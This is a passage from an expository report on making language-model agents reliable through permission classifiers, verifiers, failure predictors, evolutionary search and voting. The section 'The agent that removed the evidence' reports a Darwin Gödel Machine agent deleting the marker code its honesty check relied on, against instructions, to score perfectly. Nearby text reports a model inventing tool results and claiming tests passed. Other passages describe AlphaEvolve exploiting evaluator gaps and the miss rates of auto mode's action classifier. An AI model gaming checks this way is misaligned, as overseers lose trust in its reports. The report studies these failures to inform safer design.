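| Approving actions | The employee's request and a proposed action, such as submitting a claim | Allow or block | The harness carries out the action, tells the agent to find another way or asks the employee |
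| Judging work | One filled-in row or the finished spreadsheet | A score, or a pass or fail | The harness accepts the work, orders another attempt or picks the best of several |
| Predicting failure | The run so far | The chance that the run will fail | The harness lets the run continue, restarts it or calls the employee |

A classifier that screens what an agent reads is an input filter, and one that judges the agent's work is a verifier. Their errors have different consequences. If an input filter wrongly removes a hotel's invoice, the agent reports a missing receipt, whereas if a verifier approves a spreadsheet that contains a mistake, the mistake ends up in the accounts.

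### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a large firm's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 harmful actions and misses 5, but it also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (r × c) / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

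where r is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions that the classifier catches and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags. If half of the actions were harmful, 99% of the same classifier's alarms would be real. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples can therefore make a classifier look far more useful than it will be at work. For half of the alarms to be real in the firm's case, the classifier could flag only about one harmless action in a thousand.

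Most classifiers produce a score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which the harness blocks an action. A lower threshold catches more harm but interrupts more work. If a harmful action costs M, a false alarm costs F and the score is an accurate probability of harm p, blocking is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a wrongly submitted claim takes ten hours to fix and a false alarm takes the agent one minute to handle. The harness should block any claim with more than a 1 in 601 chance of being wrong, even though most of the blocked claims will be correct. If each false alarm instead takes ten minutes of an employee's time, the threshold rises to about 1 in 61.

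### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files, and they nearly always agreed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. Auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

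Fixed rules settle many actions before they reach the classifier. The harness always allows the agent to read and search files, and it allows edits inside the project folder because users can review them later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which is a language model. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it evaluates the action again with step-by-step reasoning, and often allows it. When the classifier does block an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user to step in.

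The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor planted instructions could influence the verdict. Leaving them out also improved the classifier's test results. However, without them it cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

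Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for the whole process:

| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real actions that went too far) | Misses (1,000 artificial data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, as in the earlier example, the quick check alone would miss about 7 of them and raise about 8,500 false alarms. The whole process would miss 17 and raise about 400. The quick check alone would therefore be better only if one missed harmful action were worse than about 780 false alarms. That is unlikely for a programmer working on a test machine, where a false alarm usually means one retry, but it could easily be true for an agent that pays invoices.

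The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests about running computer systems that made clear what the user wanted but not how much the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions. One reason is that 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks.

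The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions that reached it, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones. It blocked dangerous actions slightly less often than harmless ones, so a block didn't indicate danger. These figures don't contradict the 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and no classifier can find a limit in a request that leaves it out. But people often leave out such limits when they give agents open-ended work.

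Clear dangers are easier to catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of a set of plainly dangerous commands, while paid testers caught 13.6%. Filters generally work less well against people who adapt to them, although developers can adapt too. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with purpose-built attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, which reduced its miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. On attacks the developers had not seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version would have missed. Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these later tests.

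### Choosing the best of several runs

A verifier can make an agent more reliable without changing the agent. The harness runs the same task k times and submits a result that the verifier accepts. If the verifier were perfect, the success rate would equal pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for imperfect verifiers. If the harness makes N attempts and hands in a random one of those accepted,

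success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that an attempt is accepted at all. Suppose the expenses agent gets a spreadsheet right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right spreadsheets and 20% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, and s is 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.48:

| Attempts | Hands in a right spreadsheet | Hands in a wrong one | Hands in nothing |
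|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| 2 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| 5 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | under 1% |

Ten attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct spreadsheet, but the success rate cannot rise above a/s, which is 75%. The extra attempts also double the chance of submitting a wrong spreadsheet, because they give the verifier more wrong ones to accept.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated this ceiling on short programming problems. They let models write programs until one passed a problem's standard tests, then ran a much more thorough set on it. Among programs that passed the standard tests, those by weaker models were more likely to fail the thorough ones. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a strong one.

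Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing cost nothing. If the penalty was larger than the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

Extra attempts can do harm because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent gets half of the employees' accounts right 80% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, with the same verifier as before. A right spreadsheet is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −1. On average, a single attempt is worth 0.30 per account, two attempts are worth 0.34, and unlimited attempts are worth only 0.28. The harness soon has an accepted spreadsheet for nearly every easy account, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where an accepted spreadsheet is twice as likely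 to be wrong as right.

A verifier's error rates also depend on which model's work it checks. Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This fits the finding about weaker models, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs in the first place. At those rates, if a weak model were right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, and 3% of the strong model's. A firm that switches to a better model should still measure its verifier again, because the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

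Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on maths problems and found that at least six of them had accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one brought almost no improvement on the maths problems, but it raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

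The best verifier threshold depends on how many attempts the agent makes. In Iyengar's data on agents that repair software, one attempt without a verifier fixed 32.5% of problems. Requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some good repairs with no other attempt to fall back on. A strict threshold helped from about four attempts. However, these figures count a rejected repair as a failure, and a company might much prefer no repair to a bad one.

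### Judging each step or only the result

A verifier that checks only the finished spreadsheet can use evidence that did not exist earlier, such as whether the total matches the card statement. But it can't prevent mistakes made along the way, such as emailing a hotel about an invoice that was already in the mailbox. A verifier that checks each step could stop the email, although it would have less evidence.

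False alarms also add up over a long run, just as an agent's errors do. If a verifier has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each of 100 steps, it will interrupt 63% of flawless runs at least once.

Training examples are also harder to get for steps than for whole runs. If a developer labels every step with the run's final result, good steps count as failures because of a later mistake, as they do in reinforcement learning. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes a more precise method, which trains a monitor on the first critical error that the agent never corrects. Suppose the expenses agent enters a taxi fare under the wrong month at step 12, corrects it at step 15 and misses a refund at step 40. If it never finds the refund, the run counts as sound up to step 40. Someone has to find that error in each failed run, which takes more work than checking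 the final result.

### Predicting failure before the end

If a classifier could predict early that a run would fail, the harness could save time by stopping it. Researchers usually measure such predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Reported AUROCs for recent predictors range from 0.85 to 0.94.

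In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores mostly reflect which tasks are hard. In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, even though it cannot distinguish successful runs from failed runs of the same task.

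When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, predictors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in a run. Scores rose as runs went on but were lower for stronger models. In a simulation with recorded runs, stopping runs early let an agent solve more tasks on the same budget only when the predictor scored about 0.84 to 0.93. On another set of runs, even a perfect predictor did not help at smaller budgets.

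Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful. In the same simulations, a harness that ranked tasks by their expected difficulty and cost solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as one that took them in the order they came. A finance department could use a predictor to decide which accounts to give the agent, but not when to interrupt it.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report more optimistic results in *Doomed from the Start*. Their classifiers, which use the model's internal activity, predicted failure from the first round of interaction and saved computation by stopping runs early. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried similar classifiers on programming tasks, the average score within tasks was only about 0.51. The two results may be compatible, because a classifier can save computation by recognising hopeless tasks even if it can't predict which attempts at the same task will fail.

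An agent's stated confidence also becomes informative late in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run but no more than 0.60 halfway through. They suggest that agents often change their line of search, so early confidence refers to one they later abandon. On command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less often, the halfway scores were between 0.66 and 0.78. All these scores come from comparing runs of different tasks, so they too may partly reflect task difficulty.

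For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. This produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway to reconsider, and took a similar number of steps. But starting again is safe only if the failed attempt changed nothing, as when the agent only searches the web.

### Acting only above a confidence threshold

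In selective action, the agent acts only when it is confident enough and otherwise leaves the task to a person, much like with Maes and Kozierok's "do-it" threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage (the share of tasks on which the agent acts) and the error rate on those tasks.

The research tasks of Li and colleagues show how much coverage this can cost. The models failed on about 62% of runs. The other figures below follow from the average share of failures that each threshold caught and the average share of its alarms that were real, so they are approximate:

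| Final confidence required | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62% |
| 80% | 70% | 48% |
| 90% | 46% | 32% |

Withholding answers below 90% confidence roughly halves the error rate, but it removes more than half of all answers, including about one in six of the correct ones. About a third of the remaining answers are still wrong because the models are overconfident. A designer therefore has to choose the threshold from measured results, not from the models' stated confidence.

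Conformal prediction methods choose such thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a firm has kept 99 wrong spreadsheets, along with the agent's stated confidence in each. It sorts them by confidence and sets the threshold at the 90th lowest value. If the next wrong spreadsheet arises under the same conditions, its confidence is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the agent will act on at most 10% of its wrong spreadsheets on average. Ruan and colleagues offer a similar guarantee for successful runs, in which the user chooses what share of them must survive early stopping.

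The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the agent may then almost never act. It limits the share of wrong spreadsheets that are accepted, which differs from the share of accepted spreadsheets that are wrong. Because it is an average, it can hold overall while failing badly for a rare kind of case, such as receipts in a foreign language.

The guarantee fails when conditions change. If the firm starts sending staff to Japan and the agent confidently misreads Japanese receipts, half of its wrong spreadsheets might score above the old threshold. The sorting was correct, but the new spreadsheets differ from the old ones. A new model, a redesigned card statement or a person trying to get a false claim approved can have the same effect.

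Collecting fresh examples can take too long. To let through at most 1% of wrong spreadsheets, the firm needs at least 99 recorded mistakes. If 100 employees each submit one spreadsheet a month and the agent gets one in fifty wrong, collecting them will take about four years, and the firm will probably have replaced the model by then.

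## What do evolutionary methods add?

Developers can use evolutionary search on parts of an agent that reinforcement learning does not change, such as its instructions and the harness's code. They can do this without access to the model's weights, which many companies keep private.

### The loop, on twelve old spreadsheets

Suppose a firm has twelve old expense spreadsheets with known correct answers. With the instruction "Search the mailbox for the merchant's name", its agent gets five of them right. A language model then writes three variants of the instruction, and the agent tries each one on the same twelve:

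- "Search for the exact amount as well" gets seven right.
- "Open the attachments as well" gets six right.
- "Accept the first message you find" gets three right.

The firm drops the last variant and asks for new ones based on the other two. One of the new variants combines both ideas and gets nine right. Each round repeats variation, scoring by the fitness function, and selection. Variation can mean changing one candidate (mutation) or combining two (crossover). Nobody has to know in advance which change will help, but only the score guides the search.

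The same loop can work on very different parts of an agent:

| What varies | How a new variant arises | Example for the expenses agent |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | An algorithm changes or mixes their conditions | If a charge is foreign and has no invoice, ask the employee |
| Network weights | An algorithm adds random noise to them | A slightly different copy of the language model |
| Prompts (written instructions) | A language model rewrites them | "Search for the exact amount as well" |
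| Programs | A language model edits the code | Code that turns a card statement into rows |
| The harness | A coding agent edits its own tools and control loop | A mailbox search that fetches every page of results |

### Learning classifier systems

John Holland, who popularized genetic algorithms, applied them to if-then rules in the 1970s. In his learning classifier systems, each rule has a condition made of 1s, 0s and # signs, where # means "either". Suppose a condition's three positions show whether a charge is in a foreign currency, has an invoice in the mailbox and exceeds €100. The rule "10# → ask the employee" then applies to any foreign-currency charge without an invoice, whatever the amount.

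The system finds all the rules that match the current situation and chooses an action, giving more weight to rules with high fitness. It then adjusts the fitness of the rules that acted. From time to time, a genetic algorithm copies, mixes and mutates the fitter rules and deletes weaker ones.

If a reward comes only at the end of a task, the system has to share it among the rules that led to it. In Holland's bucket brigade method, each rule that acts passes part of its strength to the rules that acted just before it. Suppose one rule searches the mailbox, the next files the invoice, and the reward follows. The filing rule gains strength in the first run and can pass more to the searching rule in the second. Credit therefore moves back one step per run, and the first rule in a 100-step task gains nothing until about the hundredth success.

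Early systems also tended to fill up with overly general rules, which could survive by earning large rewards in some situations even though they were wrong in others. Stewart Wilson's XCS, from 1995, bases a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts its reward. A rule that earns 50 points every time is therefore fitter than one that earns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise.

Holland's "classifier" is a single if-then rule, not a model that checks an agent's work. The whole set of rules can serve as the agent's policy, and people can read them, which is still an advantage where someone must explain a decision.

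These systems are poorly suited to open-ended work because somebody has to choose the features beforehand. No short list of yes-or-no features captures an email about a taxi that a colleague paid for. Adding features also makes the search harder. Twenty features allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible conditions, and the system has to find the useful ones by trial, without a language model's general knowledge.

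### Evolving the weights of a language model

Evolution strategies apply the loop to a network's weights. An algorithm makes N copies of the network, adds different random noise to each copy's weights and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt:

new weights = old weights + step size × (1/N) × sum over copies of (z × noise)

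z = (copy's reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

In an example with one weight and two copies, one copy has the weight raised by 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.7, and the other has it lowered by 1 and earns 0.3. Their z values are +1 and −1, so both results increase the weight, by a total of step size × ½ × (1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1)), or 0.75 times the step size.

The z value is the same calculation as GRPO's advantage. But GRPO varies the tokens that one model chooses and then calculates a gradient, while evolution strategies vary the model's weights and need no gradient, which saves memory. They also don't have to assign credit to individual steps of a long run, because each copy gets one score for everything it did.

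In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to train seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, with just 30 copies per round. Researchers had long assumed that the method would be hopeless with billions of weights. The models were trained on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Average accuracy rose from about 8% to 44% with evolution strategies and to 29% with GRPO. The smallest model reached 14.4% with evolution strategies and at most 0.5% with GRPO.

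According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), one explanation for the small number of copies is that only a few directions of change in the weights strongly affect the score.

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers without checking whether they were correct. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Evolution strategies did not cause this, even without the penalty. The final reward also varied much less across four training runs with evolution strategies. This makes training more predictable, but it does not show that the trained model succeeds more consistently at its tasks.

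A retest by Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, was less favourable to evolution strategies. It used the same implementation on two small models and four sets of problems, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Most gaps were about four percentage points or less, but on Countdown one Llama model reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8% for that model with evolution strategies and at most 14.5% with GRPO. The two studies therefore got similar results for evolution strategies here and differed mainly in how well GRPO worked.

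Abdi and colleagues also found that training a model on Countdown with evolution strategies damaged an older skill. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, eventually fell by about 10%, and it was still falling after the Countdown score had levelled off. GRPO caused no such decline and changed the weights about a thousand times less. The experiment followed only one model and one older skill, but it suggests that using evolution strategies to improve an expenses agent's sums could make its emails worse. A fitness function that covers only the sums would not detect this.

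### AlphaEvolve and evolved programs

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its loop:

1. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs.
2. The system draws earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
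3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The best correct programs go back into the database.

The database can hold several separate populations to keep the search from settling on one idea too early. For the same reason, it can keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if one scores lower than the other.

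Google DeepMind's first results, reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), came from problems whose solutions could be scored precisely. An evolved rule for assigning jobs to computers had been in use for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another program sped up one frequent calculation in the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

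A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added results from other fields. AlphaEvolve's changes to a network that plans the flow of electricity raised the share of cases with workable solutions from 14% to over 88%. The logistics company FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routes by 10.4%. These are Google's own figures for a product it now sells, which has been generally available since July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). The approach does not depend on Google's models. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

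The job-scheduling rule shows how evolutionary methods can improve reliability. Most of the language model's proposals could be wrong, because the evaluator discarded the bad ones. Engineers can read and test the resulting code, which runs without a language model. An expenses firm could evolve the code that converts card statements into rows. The agent would then have one fewer task to get right every month, although the code could still fail when the bank changes the statement's layout.

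Designing the evaluator is the hard part of using evolutionary methods. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and usually set each one up within a few hours. But the experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements raise the score smoothly, and that it did much better with advice from an expert in the particular problem. They consider it the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

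### GEPA and evolved prompts

GEPA evolves the prompts in a system built on language models without changing the models' weights. It runs the system on a few tasks and gives a language model the record and score of each run, along with any evaluator comments, such as error messages. The model identifies what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to the pool of candidates.

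The written comments are the main advantage over reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, a failed spreadsheet contributes only a low reward, but a record of the agent stopping at the twentieth search result can lead directly to the instruction "Fetch the remaining results".

GEPA also keeps every version that scores highest on at least one task, unless another version does at least as well on every task. It then chooses which one to build on at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks each one leads, rather than always using the version with the best average. If one prompt is best at hotel tasks and another at taxi tasks, the search can continue from both, even if hotel tasks are more common.

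Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared it with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, a small open model:

| Test | Before | After GRPO | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
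| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs on each test, while GEPA used an average of 3,936. GEPA's largest gains came on tasks where better instructions can explain a procedure, such as searching for the document that the first search missed. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where a better prompt may help less. A better GRPO set-up might narrow the gap, since GRPO's results varied so much in the Countdown experiments.

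The method also works on models whose weights are private. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts evolved for the small Qwen model raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score to 62.0 when reused unchanged. A firm that replaces its model may therefore keep much of the benefit, though it should test the prompts again.

Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the score to search for prompts that make a model fail. One added a few true but irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a request. It reduced GPT-5 Mini's success rate on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of writing its answer. Developers could use such a search before deployment to find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

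### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for language-model agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests.

The system starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks and, if it looks promising, on more, up to 200. Every agent that can still edit code stays in the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

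After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying models did not change. The improvements included a tool that edits single passages instead of whole files, and a procedure that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. Some of the gain therefore came from using more computation on each task.

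In one comparison testing the design, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In another, the system kept only the latest agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

The changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original. The gains transferred less evenly between tests. The agent evolved on SWE-bench reached 28.9% on Polyglot, but the one evolved on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

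SWE-bench has since turned out to be flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, the version Zhang and colleagues used. At least 59.4% of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. The original and evolved agents ran on the same model, so these flaws probably don't explain the whole rise, but they make the 50% figure a poor estimate of how many real software problems the agent could solve.

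Several successors change how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the results of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience. Hyperagents, from 2026, can alter its own procedure for making changes, which Zhang and colleagues' system could not do, and it achieved gains in more than one field, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Rewriting tools during a task can help reliability but also harm it, because the agent relies on the new tool before anyone has tested it on other tasks.

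### Can evolution select for reliability?

An evolutionary search can favour consistent agents only if its fitness function rewards consistency. Two versions of an agent can have the same success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) but very different rates of succeeding on three attempts out of three (pass^3), so the fitness function would have to count only tasks that a version gets right every time. GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both selected for average scores, so their results do not show that evolution makes agents more consistent.

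Selecting for pass^3 takes three times as many runs, and the number needed rises further as agents improve. To tell a 50% success rate from a 40% one, a firm needs about 200 runs of each version for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. To tell 99% from 98%, it needs about 1,200 runs of each, which is as many monthly spreadsheets as a firm with 100 employees produces in a year.

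Rare disasters are even harder to select against. A version that invents a receipt once in 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of completing 50 test runs without inventing one. A heavy penalty for invented receipts won't affect the selection of a version that never invents one during the search.

The version that scores best also tends to look better than it is, partly because of luck. If a firm tests twenty versions of an agent on ten spreadsheets each, and every version has a true success rate of 60%, the best score will average about 87%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full test, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. This kind of luck may explain some of the best agent's lower score on the full test.

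Developers can guard against this by holding back some tasks for a final test, as Agrawal and colleagues did. In one experiment, a version of GEPA that also combined prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on IFBench from 36.9 to 28.2, even though the prompts had done well on the tasks used to select them. Scoring each candidate on many varied cases also helps. Georgiev and colleagues looked for general mathematical constructions by averaging each candidate's score over many sizes of the problem, so a trick that worked for only one size raised the average only slightly.

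### The agent that removed the evidence

More tests cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in their evaluators. For example, when an evaluator checked a condition only at certain points, AlphaEvolve produced a solution that violated the condition between them. Zhang and colleagues saw a clearer case of such exploitation in the Darwin Gödel Machine while trying to make its agents more honest.

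The model in those agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes invented tool results when it had to read a very long text. In one run, it wrote a command to test some software and a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues used the evolutionary loop to look for a fix.

The harness added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a tool call. Agents earned up to 1 point for avoiding imitated calls and, if they made none, up to 1 more for using real tools whenever they called the model. The score was an average over three programming tasks.

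In 150 rounds, the search found two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 after its ancestors had tried, among other things, to detect and remove invented tool results. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The check therefore found no imitated markers, even though the model could still invent results.

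An automatic search would have chosen agent 114, and only a person who read the code could see why that was wrong. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding it was not enough because the agents could still edit the markers it relied on. A safer design would generate the evidence in a part of the system that the agents cannot change.

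### Evolution as an offline designer

Evolutionary search is most useful today for designing agents before deployment. A firm can evolve prompts, tools or small programs on old cases, have an engineer read the winning changes, test them on new cases and then freeze them. A bad variant wastes only computing time, as long as it runs on copies of the mailbox and accounts. This approach suits the parts of the expenses job that have a clear answer, such as reading card statements or finding every message about a charge.

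There is little evidence that evolutionary methods help with open-ended work that can't be scored automatically. AlphaEvolve's successes involved running times, routes and mathematical quantities, GEPA was tested mostly on tasks with known answers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's programming tasks came with tests. None of these tasks required judging whether a client dinner was a reasonable expense or whether an email would annoy hotel staff.

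People could supply those judgements, but trying 80 versions on 60 cases each would take 800 hours of an expert's time at ten minutes per case. A language-model judge would be much cheaper, but a search that tries thousands of variations has many chances to find one that the judge wrongly rewards.

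## Can redundancy, checks and limits make up for an unreliable model?

Engineers often build dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail. Computer memory, for example, can store extra bits with each piece of data so that the hardware can repair an error. Similarly, a harness can ask a language model the same question several times and take the majority answer, check the answer with ordinary code, or limit the damage that a wrong answer can do. These methods work very well for small steps with one right answer but much less well for judgement, partly because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

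### What three votes are worth

Suppose three models each judge whether a charge was a business expense, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and nine such models would bring it below 0.1%.

Now suppose all three fail together on 5% of the charges, perhaps because the receipts are misleading. Each model is still right on 90% of all charges, so it must be right on 94.7% of the rest (0.90/0.95). The majority is right on 99.2% of the rest, or 94.2% of all charges. Adding more models cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 95%.

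*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same description, without discussing it with one another. The researchers ran all the programs on a million random inputs, and 23 programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

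Many of the shared mistakes came from the harder parts of the problem. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0° and forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson did not blame the problem description, which an earlier project had already tested and corrected.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. The study used 23 models, five harnesses and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial test. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many had made the same mistake of using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

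Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which any two good programs could outvote. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,452 still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each. That is close to the average of about 406 failures for the other 20 faulty programs on their own, so voting mostly removed unusual mistakes and left the shared ones.

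### Shared errors among language models

Language models make many of the same mistakes even when different companies train them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, so a firm that upgrades all the models it uses as judges may get better individual judgements but less benefit from having them vote.

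A common formula converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

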